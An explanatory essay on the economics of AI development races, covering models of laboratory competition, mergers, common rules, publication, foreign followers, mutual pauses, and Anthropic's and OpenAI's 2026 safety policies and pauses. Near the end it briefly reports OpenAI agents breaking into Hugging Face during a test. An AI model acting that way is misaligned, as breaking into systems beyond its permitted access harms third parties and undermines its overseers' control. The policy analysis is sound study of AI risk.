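The research share jumps from 11 to 50 to 95 per cent while the stopping point only doubles, because the hazard saved by a month of delay rises slowly as laboratories speed up. The saving is about 6.8 per cent at a research share of 25 per cent and 8.9 per cent at 75 per cent. Four laboratories would need a saving of 10.6 per cent to hold back. The saving does not reach that level at any research share, so they put everything except the 5 per cent for safety into research and leave nothing for customers.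 No real company would run this way. The model produces this result because its payoff leaves out revenue earned during the takeoff period. The rows for four and five laboratories are best read as showing that competition is strong enough to push laboratories to whatever limit they face.

The two forces behind the race multiply each other, because counting only a third of the danger makes every private reason for speed three times as strong, including the hope of winning. If the contest ended, so that arrival dates no longer affected the prize, three laboratories would drop to a research share of 0.33 per cent and the chance of catastrophe to 12 per cent. If the contest stayed but each laboratory counted all the danger from its own research, the research share would be 3.1 per cent and the risk 33 per cent. The contest accounts for 91 per cent of the gap between the race and the common rule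 if it is removed first, and 39 per cent if it is removed second. Gan also reports the average, 65 per cent.

### Slowing the race with every firm intact

A common rule works far better than the other measures only if the country can wait. The 6 per cent result requires laboratories to spread 18 months of work over almost six years. If a foreign rival limits the delay to 12 months, the best common rule sets the research share at 7.7 per cent and leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe. Two laboratories racing without any rule would take 28 months, with a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe. With a delay of about a year, a common rule for three laboratories is therefore only slightly safer than merging two of them and letting the remaining two compete.

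Restraint by a single laboratory achieves about a quarter of what the common rule does. If one laboratory cuts its research share to 0.06 per cent, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. The other two slow down because they now face only each other, and in a two-way contest a month's head start is worth 2.25 per cent of a laboratory's stake instead of 2.5 per cent. If the first laboratory cuts its share only to 10 per cent, the risk is 68 per cent.

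If one laboratory slows down slightly, its rivals may not respond at all. Gan finds that when laboratories start nearly level, rivals respond to one laboratory's restraint by slowing down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value of the business each keeps, where N is the number of laboratories, and by speeding up if it is less. For three laboratories the threshold is 3, which is the ratio assumed in the model, so rivals do not change their pace. An agreement by all three to slow down would not hold without enforcement either, because at the agreed pace each would gain about 2.75 per cent by finishing a month sooner and would bear less than 0.1 per cent of extra hazard.

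Laboratories respond to lower danger by racing harder, which offsets part of the benefit of a higher safety share. If every laboratory had to use 25 per cent of its compute for safety, racing laboratories would raise their research share from 50 to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would be 54 per cent. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, it would be 4 per cent. Laboratories would also speed up if safety research became a quarter more productive, so the risk would fall from 75 to 66 per cent, rather than to the 63 per cent expected if they kept their pace. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so it could lower risk only in these two ways.

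A safety requirement does more if something also limits research. In the companion paper, Gan studies one regulated laboratory that takes extra safety compute from its customers and keeps its research share at 50 per cent. A constant safety share of about 15 per cent lowers the risk from 75 to 58 per cent. Making the same total sacrifice early, when each unit of safety knowledge protects against more of the danger ahead, lowers it to 51 per cent. Neither schedule delays any step in capability. The AI Futures Project would go further and pair a minimum of 25 per cent for safety with a minimum of 70 per cent for outside customers, which leaves 5 per cent for capability research.

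Full publication is the most surprising remedy. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, all of them would build on one shared frontier, and speeding up would no longer put anyone ahead. Publication would also remove the hazard externality. With N laboratories, one laboratory's research would move the shared frontier only an Nth as far as an equal effort by all of them, so it would bring that laboratory an Nth of the time saved and an Nth of the danger. Because both shrink by the same factor, each laboratory would choose the research share that a common rule would set, 0.06 per cent, with a risk of 6 per cent.

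This depends on publication being complete and instant. If laboratories published three months late, a firm would have a three-month lead on each of its findings, which in the model multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.25. If firms kept some research private, they would again have a reason to speed up. Foreign laboratories would also read the published findings, which Gan leaves out of the model. The AI Futures Project considers total publication less attractive for one country acting alone and proposes it mainly for safety research. A company that used that compute for capability work would pay for all of it and share the benefit with its competitors.

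| Measure for three laboratories | Research share | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 75% |
| One laboratory slows to 0.06% | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| All spend 25% on safety, research unrestricted | 75% | 54% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule, no deadline | 0.06% | 6% |
| Full and immediate publication | 0.06% | 6% |

#### What a merger adds

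With one laboratory, N is 1, so the contest term vanishes and the discount term shrinks to r. A merged laboratory therefore stops exactly where the common rule does. Its safety advantage comes from having no rivals and from bearing all the danger that falls on the industry. A rule on research shares reproduces both effects while the firms keep competing on products, prices and staff.

A common rule and a merger differ mainly in enforcement. Under a common rule, each laboratory keeps its full incentive to cheat, so someone has to monitor how it uses its compute. A merged laboratory has no domestic competitor to cheat against. A merger would also combine the firms' compute, which the model leaves out because it assumes each laboratory keeps its own compute however many there are. At the same research share, three times the compute would speed up research by about 73 per cent.

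The model leaves out both harm to the public and what customers lose when better AI systems arrive years later. A government could therefore want a slower or faster pace than the laboratories would choose together, and it could write either into a common rule.

### Testing the assumptions

Gan assumes that laboratories devote half their compute to research, which the model does not explain, and picks the value of k that makes this the stable outcome for three firms. At that research share, a month of delay saves 8.25 per cent. Discounting and the hazard externality account for 0.75 per cent, so k is set so that the contest accounts for the other 7.5 per cent. A different value of k would change the results as much as a merger. Halving k gives a research share of 8 per cent and a risk of 49 per cent, lower than the figure for two laboratories. Doubling it pushes three laboratories to 95 per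 cent. Lowering the prize's share of industry value from a half to a quarter has almost the same effect as halving k.

Real laboratories may spend more than half their compute on research. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent at most 27 per cent of its compute budget on paying customers in the first half of 2026, and at least 66 per cent on training, research and internal use. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the company spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on running models in 2025, so research was about 60 per cent of the two combined. OpenAI's share fell from about three quarters in 2024 to about half in 2025, according to estimates that Gan collects. These are shares of spending and include some safety work. The choice of research share matters little, because refitting the model to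 75 per cent gives a risk of 79 per cent, and refitting it to 25 per cent gives 66 per cent.

The assumed danger matters much more. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the forecasting group Samotsvety's 2022 estimate for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. A common rule then lowers the risk to about 4 per cent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest also explains less of the gap, 44 per cent on average instead of 65. Removing only the contest would leave a risk of about 10 per cent, and removing only the hazard externality about 8 per cent. At 25 per cent, a policy that made each firm pay for all the harm it risks, such as strict liability, would therefore lower the risk slightly more than one that reduced the rewards of winning. At 75 per cent the order is reversed.

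Surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, though these are not specific to a full-speed takeoff. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 per cent, no value of k produces the assumed research share. At 10 per cent, a month of delay saves only 0.63 per cent of hazard, less than the 0.75 per cent needed to offset discounting and the externality, so laboratories would go past 50 per cent even with no contest between them. The saving would exceed the 0.25 per cent needed to justify the delay for the industry as a whole, so a common rule would still slow laboratories down, but there would be much less danger for it to remove.

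If a full-speed takeoff takes less than about 13 months, no value of k makes a 50 per cent research share stable. A nine-month takeoff has the same 75 per cent risk in half the time, so each extra month of exposure is more dangerous and delay saves less. A laboratory whose rivals chose 50 per cent would do better either by almost stopping or by racing flat out. Gan cites forecasts whose median takeoff periods range from 9 to 18 months, so this problem affects a good part of the plausible range. With k kept at 0.075, laboratories race at the 95 per cent limit in the 9-month and 12-month cases, and their risk is 77 to 79 per cent. A 36-month takeoff gives a research share of 33 per cent and a risk of 66 per cent.

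Each laboratory also picks one research share for the whole period and cannot react when a rival changes pace, which rules out the conditional restraint that Fudenberg and Koh study. The model fixes safety spending at 5 per cent. A laboratory free to change it would move its customers' compute into safety, since serving customers earns nothing in the model, and so would be more careful than the racing laboratories in the table. Real firms need the revenue and would have less compute to spare. Another of Gan's papers, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), covers restraint between countries.

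#### If every laboratory adds its own danger

The main version of the model splits a fixed amount of hazard among the laboratories, so at a given research share, five laboratories are as dangerous as two. This isolates the effect of competition on incentives but leaves out the added danger of independent failures.

In an alternative version, each laboratory creates a third of the original industry hazard and counts a third of its own hazard, however many rivals it has. The stopping point becomes 3r + 3k(1 − 1/N)p. A new rival gives each laboratory more odds to take from the others, but it also makes the prize a smaller part of industry value, and beyond three laboratories the second effect is stronger. Gan finds that research shares can therefore fall as laboratories join, although total risk still rises with each laboratory added, from one to five. The last two columns give the approximate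 solutions.

| Laboratories | Stopping point, shared hazard | Chance of catastrophe | Stopping point, fixed hazard per laboratory | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 0.25% | 6% | 0.75% | 4% |
| Two | 5.0% | 53% | 7.5% | 56% |
| Three | 8.3% | 75% | 8.3% | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 81% | 8.0% | 83% |
| Five | 12.5% | 81% | 7.5% | 87% |

In the alternative version, laboratories have the same stopping point whether there are two or five of them, and would choose a research share of about 35 per cent in either case. Five laboratories are no more reckless individually than two, but they are more dangerous together because there are more of them.

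A merger now has a safety benefit that a common rule lacks, because it leaves one programme that could fail instead of three. The benefit is small in this scenario. Three laboratories under a common rule still reach 6 per cent, and a merged laboratory reaches 4 per cent if it voluntarily spends 55 months on work it could finish in 18.

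## What a foreign rival changes

Merging a country's two closest laboratories removes one competitor, but how much safety this adds depends on who the next competitor is. The following example shows why, using made-up numbers that don't come from any of the papers and the rule from Armstrong's model that the leader's safety cannot exceed its lead divided by enmity.

Suppose the leading laboratory has a capability of 0.90, a domestic runner-up has 0.85 and a foreign team has 0.60. The domestic runner-up would mind losing to a compatriot only moderately, so its enmity is 0.5. The foreign team would find the leader's victory as bad as a disaster, so its enmity is 1. Dividing the leader's capability advantage over each rival by that rival's enmity gives a limit on the leader's safety of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 from the domestic runner-up and 0.30/1 = 0.3 from the foreign team. The lower limit applies,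 so the leader's safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. If the two domestic laboratories merge and their capability stays at 0.90, only the foreign team's limit remains, so safety rises to 0.3 and the chance of disaster falls to 70 per cent.

If the foreign team is also at 0.85, it keeps the leader's safety at 0.05 even without the domestic runner-up, so the merger has no effect.

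| Foreign team's capability | Limit from the domestic runner-up | Limit from the foreign team | Leader's safety before the merger | After the merger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Merging helps most when the nearest rival is domestic, but which rival counts as nearest depends partly on enmity. The foreign team minds losing twice as much as the domestic runner-up does, so the merger becomes pointless once the foreign team reaches 0.80, even though it is still behind the runner-up at that point.

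A partial merger may also achieve little. If a third domestic laboratory stood at 0.84 with enmity 0.5, merging the first two would raise the leader's safety only from 0.10 to 0.12, and the government would have to merge all three to reach 0.3.

The example assumes that the merged laboratory is no more capable than the old leader. If pooling raised its capability to 0.95, its safety against a foreign team at 0.85 would be 0.10 instead of 0.05, so a merger could help even against a close foreign rival. The example also holds the foreign team's capability fixed, although a real team might speed up in response to the merger.

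### How close the rivals are

The first row of the table is closest to the situation in late 2026. Release dates are a rough guide to capability, but the November models came out close together, which suggests that each leading American laboratory's nearest rival is another American one and that the Chinese laboratories are some months behind.

China's lag is hard to measure. *Agreements Have a Clock* uses a lead over China of four to eight months, which is the AI Futures Project's judgement rather than a measurement. Suppose a domestic rival is one month behind, a foreign rival is six months behind, and every month is worth the same amount of capability. The foreign rival would then set the limit on the leader's safety only if losing mattered more than six times as much to it as to the domestic rival.

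Estimates of China's lag are easy to confuse with estimates of how far open models lag. Open models are those whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run, and their lag is the time they take to match the best closed models, regardless of country. China's lag compares the best Chinese and American models, whether open or closed. If an American company published the weights of its strongest model, the open lag could disappear immediately without Chinese developers making any progress. If a Chinese company kept its best model closed, a ranking of open models would make China look further behind than it is. China's lag matters for who wins the race between states, while the open lag is a better measure of how quickly everyone else can build on the leaders' work.

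Both comparisons usually cover only released models, so a country whose firms hold back their best systems for longer will look weaker than it is.

### A follower that learns from the leader

A leader could stop for longer than its head start before a follower catches up, because the follower learns partly from the leader. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* adds a foreign follower to the takeoff model from the domestic calibration. The follower starts six months behind and races at full speed whatever the leader does. It advances through its own research and through *diffusion*, the spread of algorithmic knowledge from the leading country. Diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the remaining capability gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows.

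In a simplified version with constant speeds, suppose the follower is six units behind and normally advances one unit a month, 0.8 from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower covers about 4.1 units in the next six months. Diffusion weakens as the gap narrows, so the last 1.9 units take another six months. The *catch-up time*, the months a follower needs to reach a leader that has stopped, is therefore 12 months, although the lead was only six months.

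Gan takes both the lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, and calculates how important diffusion must be for the two figures to be consistent. In the full model, diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured this share. In the constant-speed version, the same catch-up time would imply a share of 94 per cent with a four-month lead and 58 per cent with an eight-month lead.

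The follower's own research is also assumed to advance as if it had 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute, which seems low for a country with as many serious developers as China. The leader has less time if the follower relies less on diffusion and more on its own research. With a six-month lag, the catch-up time falls to 7.6 months when diffusion supplies 41 per cent of progress, and to 4.4 months when the follower has the leader's compute and learns nothing from the leader.

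A government can lengthen the catch-up time by slowing diffusion or the follower's own research. In the full model, halving the rate of diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises it to 13.3. Gan treats better protection of algorithms as a way to slow diffusion, and restrictions on hardware as a way to slow the follower's research. The estimates don't include the cost of either policy.

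### The safest pace at home can be too slow

In the domestic calibration, the best common rule set the research share at 0.06 per cent and left a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the leader keeps to that share while a foreign follower races, the follower overtakes it after about 13.6 months, only slightly later than if the leader had stopped completely.

A leader keeps its lead indefinitely only if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's calibration, the follower's research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's full pace at the same capability and date. Pace rises with the square root of research compute, so the leader can match the follower with about 1.7 per cent of the research compute it uses at full speed. At full speed, the leader uses 50 per cent of its compute for research, so it needs a share of 0.86 per cent to keep its lead indefinitely. A share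 of 0.85 per cent is just enough to finish first, with the follower drawing level at the end of the leader's takeoff period in month 47.

Gan then calculates the global chance of catastrophe, which includes disasters that start in either country. The main version assumes that the danger ends for everyone once one country completes the takeoff period, perhaps because the winner can stop the other side's dangerous work. In another version, the follower continues until it also finishes.

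| Leader's research share | Leader's takeoff period | Disaster starts with the leader | Disaster starts with the follower | Global total | Global total if the follower also finishes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (full race) | 18 months | 67% | 13% | 80% | 99% |
| 2.5% | 38 months | 24% | 33% | 57% | 83% |
| 0.85% | 47 months | 13% | 59% | 72% | 72% |

Slowing down makes the leader's programme less dangerous because it gives safety research more time. It also gives the follower time to reach high capability, where most of the danger lies, and Gan assumes that the follower accumulates safety knowledge at only half the leader's full-speed rate. Among constant shares, 2.5 per cent gives the best balance when safety research stays at 5 per cent of compute. This comparison is based on global survival, with a small discount for delay, and rules out losing the lead. A government that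 cared more about being first than about global survival would choose a faster pace.

The ranking depends on what the model assumes about how the danger ends. If the follower goes on to finish its own takeoff period, 0.85 per cent is better than 2.5 per cent, because finishing early no longer protects anybody. A leader that believes it could shut down the danger abroad has an extra reason to hurry, but the model assumes this power without explaining it.

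Spending more on safety works better than adjusting speed alone. A leader that puts 5 per cent of its compute into research and 25 per cent into safety lowers the global risk to 41 per cent. A 12-month pause at the start, with research compute moved into safety, lowers it to 29 per cent, but 12 months is the longest the leader can stop without falling behind. If the leader keeps its full research share of 50 per cent and takes the 25 per cent for safety from compute that serves customers, it keeps its whole lead and the risk is 57 per cent, the same as with a 2.5 per cent research share and no extra safety. Within the leading country, though, laboratories that feel safer race harder unless something also limits their research.

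#### Limits that backfire

Some domestic limits on AI development raise the global risk of catastrophe. Gan tests a monthly risk ceiling, which slows development just enough to keep the hazard under a cap and moves the freed compute into safety. The ceiling lowers the chance of catastrophe on the leader's frontier from 75 to 65 per cent, but with a foreign follower racing, it raises the global chance from 80 to 97 per cent. Gan also tests a rule that makes laboratories do their research with models some months old, which lowers the leader's own risk to 68 per cent but raises the global risk to 87 per cent.

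Both limits take effect late, when models are most capable. In the calibration, three-quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the capability scale, which a leader at full speed crosses in about three months. A ceiling keeps the leader there much longer. Meanwhile, the leader's high capability feeds diffusion, so the follower nearly catches up and runs its own dangerous systems with much less safety knowledge. The follower's contribution to the global risk rises from 13 per cent in the full race to 47 per cent under the ceiling.

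A delay at the start is safer because neither country yet has very capable systems, and the leader gains safety knowledge that protects it for the rest of the period. Constant limits on research fall in between because they spread the delay over the whole period. With a foreign rival close behind, a government designing a common rule therefore has to consider both when and how much the rule slows its laboratories.

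#### Domestic competition is still too fast

The figures do not justify leaving the domestic race alone. When a foreign follower races, a target research share of 2.5 per cent gives the best global survival. Two domestic laboratories racing each other choose 11 per cent, and three choose 50 per cent.

Merging three laboratories into two would therefore bring the country's pace closer to the target, and a common rule at 2.5 per cent would reach it without a merger. A single national laboratory that behaved as if it had no rivals would move too slowly and lose its lead in little more than a year. These comparisons combine two exercises that Gan solved separately, and they rely on the assumed 75 per cent risk at full speed.

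### Pausing together

If both countries pause and continue safety research, neither gives up its position. A 12-month mutual pause lowers the global risk to 27 per cent, hardly better than the 29 per cent from a pause by the leader alone. But a mutual pause can last longer. The risk falls to 7 per cent after 24 months and 2.3 per cent after 36 months, provided that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the follower also finishes, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79 per cent.

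Gan uses a small game with invented payoffs to ask when such a pause would hold. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances in secret gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time and 1.0 if the other catches it and resumes development. A country that stays paused while its rival advances gets 0.6. Cheating has a lower expected payoff than pausing once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32 per cent, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is just under 2.5.

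Monitoring has to provide that chance of detection before the follower can catch up. The time available shrinks during a pause because compute keeps growing even if nobody uses it for research. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Monitoring must therefore become more intensive, and it eventually costs more than the 1.5 each country gains from the agreement. With Gan's numbers, that happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost prevents an agreement from starting.

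The dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The payoffs assume milder risks than the scenario they are based on. When Gan uses the scenario's 80 per cent risk for a race, the leader would rather stay paused than resume after a breach, so its threat to resume isn't believable at first. The agreement then holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

The number of domestic firms matters for a mutual pause because a government can promise to pause only if it can make its own laboratories comply. A common rule with inspections would give it that control, as would a single project. A government that lets its firms set the pace cannot make that promise.

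### How leads and information affect a race between states

Other models of international races relate the danger to the distance between two states and to what each knows about the other. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends Armstrong's model to races in which luck matters. A state's performance is its capability minus its safety, and a parameter called *decisiveness* sets how much better performance raises its chance of winning. With a performance lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 per cent of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and 88 per cent at 10. As decisiveness approaches infinity, the leader always wins, and its safety settles at its capability lead divided by enmity, the same rule as in the merger example.

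Decisive races, in which small differences in capability determine the winner, are usually more dangerous because a little corner-cutting greatly improves a state's odds. When luck dominates, cutting corners gains almost nothing, so both states choose nearly full safety and a merger can improve little. Merging two domestic laboratories therefore helps most in decisive races, and an expert who thinks the winner of the AI race will be hard to predict should expect less from it.

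When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart and cut more corners if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that private capabilities are safer than public ones only when the race is highly decisive. In their main example, which has an enmity of 0.9, that means a decisiveness above about 6, the level at which a performance lead of 0.2 wins about 77 per cent of the time. Below that level, public capabilities are safer because they stop a weak state from gambling that its rival is weak too.

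The missile race of the late 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. The Soviet Union boasted about its missiles without proving it had them, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds as early as 1959. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, but the United States kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965. The case shows that a leader can race against a rival that is far behind. It fits the model's main claim less well, since building too many missiles is different from skimping on their safety.

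In the basic version, only the winner's safety matters. If each state runs risky tests along the way, the loser's safety matters too, and the race becomes more dangerous because each state receives only part of the benefit of its own caution. At an enmity of 1, if both states' safety matters equally and neither knows its own or the other's capability, each chooses half the safety it would choose in the basic version. Gan similarly finds that the global risk is much higher when both countries run their takeoff periods to completion.

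#### When the laggard is the dangerous one

An uneven race can be more dangerous than a close one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. Waiting helps because a state that masters the technology can deploy it without risk.

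A state that is behind may do better by deploying now than by waiting. Suppose it would certainly lose if it waited, and that deploying now gives it a 40 per cent chance of winning, a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a 50 per cent chance of changing nothing, in which case it still loses. It values a win at 0, a disaster at −1 and a loss at minus its enmity. Deploying is the better choice if 0.5 times its enmity exceeds 0.1, which means its enmity must be above 0.2. In the full model the threshold is higher, because a state that waits still has some chance of catching up.

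The overall danger is greatest when the laggard is hostile and capable enough to have a chance of winning. A laggard that is far behind gives up, and one that draws level can get the same performance from a version it understands better. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. The leader may respond to a desperate laggard by deploying earlier, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

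This appears to contradict Emery-Xu and colleagues, who find that close rivals are the ones that cut corners when a race is decisive. The findings differ because states in Emery-Xu's model choose their level of safety only once, so a close rival can win only by cutting corners. Stafford's states can wait and learn, and waiting is worthwhile when they are level because each still has a fair chance of mastering the technology first. Whether a narrow gap between the United States and China is dangerous therefore depends partly on whether both believe they have time to wait.

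Making a technology safer can make a race more dangerous. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful versions at every stage if each attempt carries less than about a 17 per cent chance of disaster. Above about 20 per cent, neither deploys while one is ahead, and both use the weaker version if they draw level. Safety research that lowered the risk per attempt from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore lead both states to deploy the most powerful versions, which they had been avoiding. Once a technology is safe enough that states would deploy it anyway, further improvements reduce the danger. Hostile rivals need a smaller improvement to reach that point, so they gain more reliably from shared safety findings than friendly ones do.

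The two main findings still hold with three racers. In some conditions of moderate enmity, two leaders and one laggard are safer than three equal racers or a single leader with two laggards. That partly resembles two American laboratories ahead of a Chinese one, but the model makes all racers equally hostile to each other, so it cannot show the effect of a friendlier relationship between the two leaders.

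### Leading and lagging states

A state that leads its foreign rival has time to slow down, but competition among its own laboratories uses up that time. If a second domestic laboratory is close behind the first, a merger or common rule lets the first be more careful without changing anything abroad. This can last only until the foreign rival catches up. In Gan's simulations, early delays, more safety research, and protection of its algorithms suit a leading state. Rules that slow its laboratories only when they reach dangerous capabilities suit it poorly unless the state behind it accepts similar limits.

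A leader that wants a rival to show restraint may have to give up its lead. Fudenberg and Koh think their results on mutual restraint, in which the leading firm waits for its rival to catch up, may also apply to the United States and China. Letting a rival catch up can be worthwhile for a firm that cares only about profit, but a government that treats its lead as a matter of national security would find that much harder to accept.

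A lagging state can affect the danger even if it never wins. In the opening example, suppose its laboratories merge and their capability rises from 0.60 to 0.70. If the leading country still has two laboratories at 0.90 and 0.85, safety stays at 0.1 because of the rivalry between them. If the leading country has already merged them, its safety falls from 0.3 to 0.2. A leading state's gain from consolidation can therefore disappear if the lagging state consolidates too, at least if pooling makes the follower stronger. In Stafford's model, the same merger could make a laggard that had given up willing to gamble, or it could let a desperate laggard catch up and become more patient.

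The lagging state has less to gain from domestic restraint. If most of its progress comes from diffusion, restraining its own laboratories slows it only a little, but letting them race also does little to put it ahead. It may contribute more through safety work. Gan considers a case in which both countries finish their takeoff periods, and the leader limits research to 7.7 per cent and puts 25 per cent into safety. The global risk is 90 per cent if the follower learns about safety at half the leader's normal rate, 51 per cent if it learns at the leader's normal rate, and 35 per cent if it keeps its own slower programme and adopts half of the leader's progress. A leading state could therefore reduce its own risk by sharing safety findings, though Stafford's results suggest holding back small improvements that would only tempt a cautious rival to deploy.

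*The IAEA Solution*, a companion study by Stafford and Trager, proposes a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing, without an outside authority. But the study finds that when the rewards of being ahead are high, the pact prevents a race only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

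Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, examine when a moratorium would serve each state's own interests. Each of two states either pauses, with no risk, or races, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Suppose the laggard is sure to lose if it pauses and would overtake a paused leader if it raced. A safe win is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C. Racing then has an expected value of 0.85 − 0.15 × C, so the laggard does better by racing unless C is above about 5.7. If the loser still enjoyed 0.3 of the winner's benefits, pausing would become the better choice once C passed about 3.7. A leader with a comfortable margin might prefer to pause at a much lower C, because it could pause and still win.

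Roussel and colleagues describe an outcome in which the leader pauses and the laggard races, although both sides tend to race when they are near parity. They argue that the perceived harm from losing control is growing and that a mutual pause is becoming more plausible. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and their preprint has not been peer reviewed. Their reasoning still shows that the laggard is harder to persuade, and that the leader can help by promising to share the benefits of winning.

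### Firms and governments in one model

None of these papers solves for the behaviour of domestic firms and rival governments together. Emery-Xu, Stafford and Roussel treat each state as a single decision-maker. Fudenberg and Koh model firms without governments, and they note in *Racing to Ruin* that one earlier study of regulating several AI firms leaves out competition between them. An older paper by Naudé and Dimitri, which Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss, covers taxes and public procurement in a race within one country.

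Gan comes closest, since he takes the research share that suits the domestic laboratories and checks its effect abroad. He lists as a limitation that the paper fixes the follower's path in advance and does not solve for a joint equilibrium, in which every laboratory and government responds to all the others.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* leaves out foreign rivals, so it may greatly overstate how much a merger would slow a country down. In its domestic calibration, a single laboratory slows to a research share of 0.06 per cent because it has no competitor. If that laboratory still had an equally advanced foreign rival for the same customers, the formula would treat the pair as two racing laboratories, each with a research share of about 11 per cent. A common rule for domestic firms could also slow them less than the model implies if they lobbied for a faster limit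 to protect their foreign sales.

The models leave out the follower's own domestic race. If Chinese firms compete with each other as hard as they do with foreign ones, they may go at full speed whatever American laboratories do, as the follower does in Gan's model. If the Chinese government imposed a common rule on its laboratories, they could slow down in response to American restraint, and the United States would lose less of its lead by pausing.

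## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

AI companies' safety decisions since 2025 give mixed evidence about whether competition makes them careless. Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted policies that let them do less on safety if their rivals are less careful, but both also delayed valuable work in the second half of 2026 despite having close competitors.

### Policies that depend on rivals

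Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions listed the safeguards the company would need at each level of AI capability, and *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes a commitment to pause development if those safeguards were not in place.

Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument,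 it will delay development until it is at least as safe as they are.

Neither promise applies when rivals are close and at least one is careless, which is when pressure to cut corners is likely to be strongest. The promise to match competitors also becomes less likely to apply as their number grows, because it requires evidence about all of them. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of convincing Anthropic, two competitors would both succeed 64 per cent of the time, and five would all succeed 33 per cent of the time.

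Anthropic explained the change as a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It said this had not happened yet but looked likely. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Neither explanation distinguishes American competitors from Chinese ones.

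Competition may have changed the wording of Anthropic's commitments more than the company's intentions. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

OpenAI added a similar provision in 2025. It said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. The provision is evidence that OpenAI expected competitive pressure, but not that the company has used the provision.

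The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if the report is right, the reorganisation could have many causes besides competition.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

OpenAI slowed down after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July 2026. It paused some work in which models could run code or reach the internet. On 7 August it also paused internal work on Astra, then an unreleased model, until it could meet stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI also paused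 some reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, for two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold.

Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said the paused work would wait as long as it took to meet the new requirements. Unlike Anthropic's February promises, that condition does not depend on the company's lead.

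In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It later wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it increasingly made safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. It also decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, even though the information is commercially sensitive. If other laboratories publish theirs too, this could, in Fudenberg and Koh's terms, shorten the delay before rivals notice that a laboratory has sped up.

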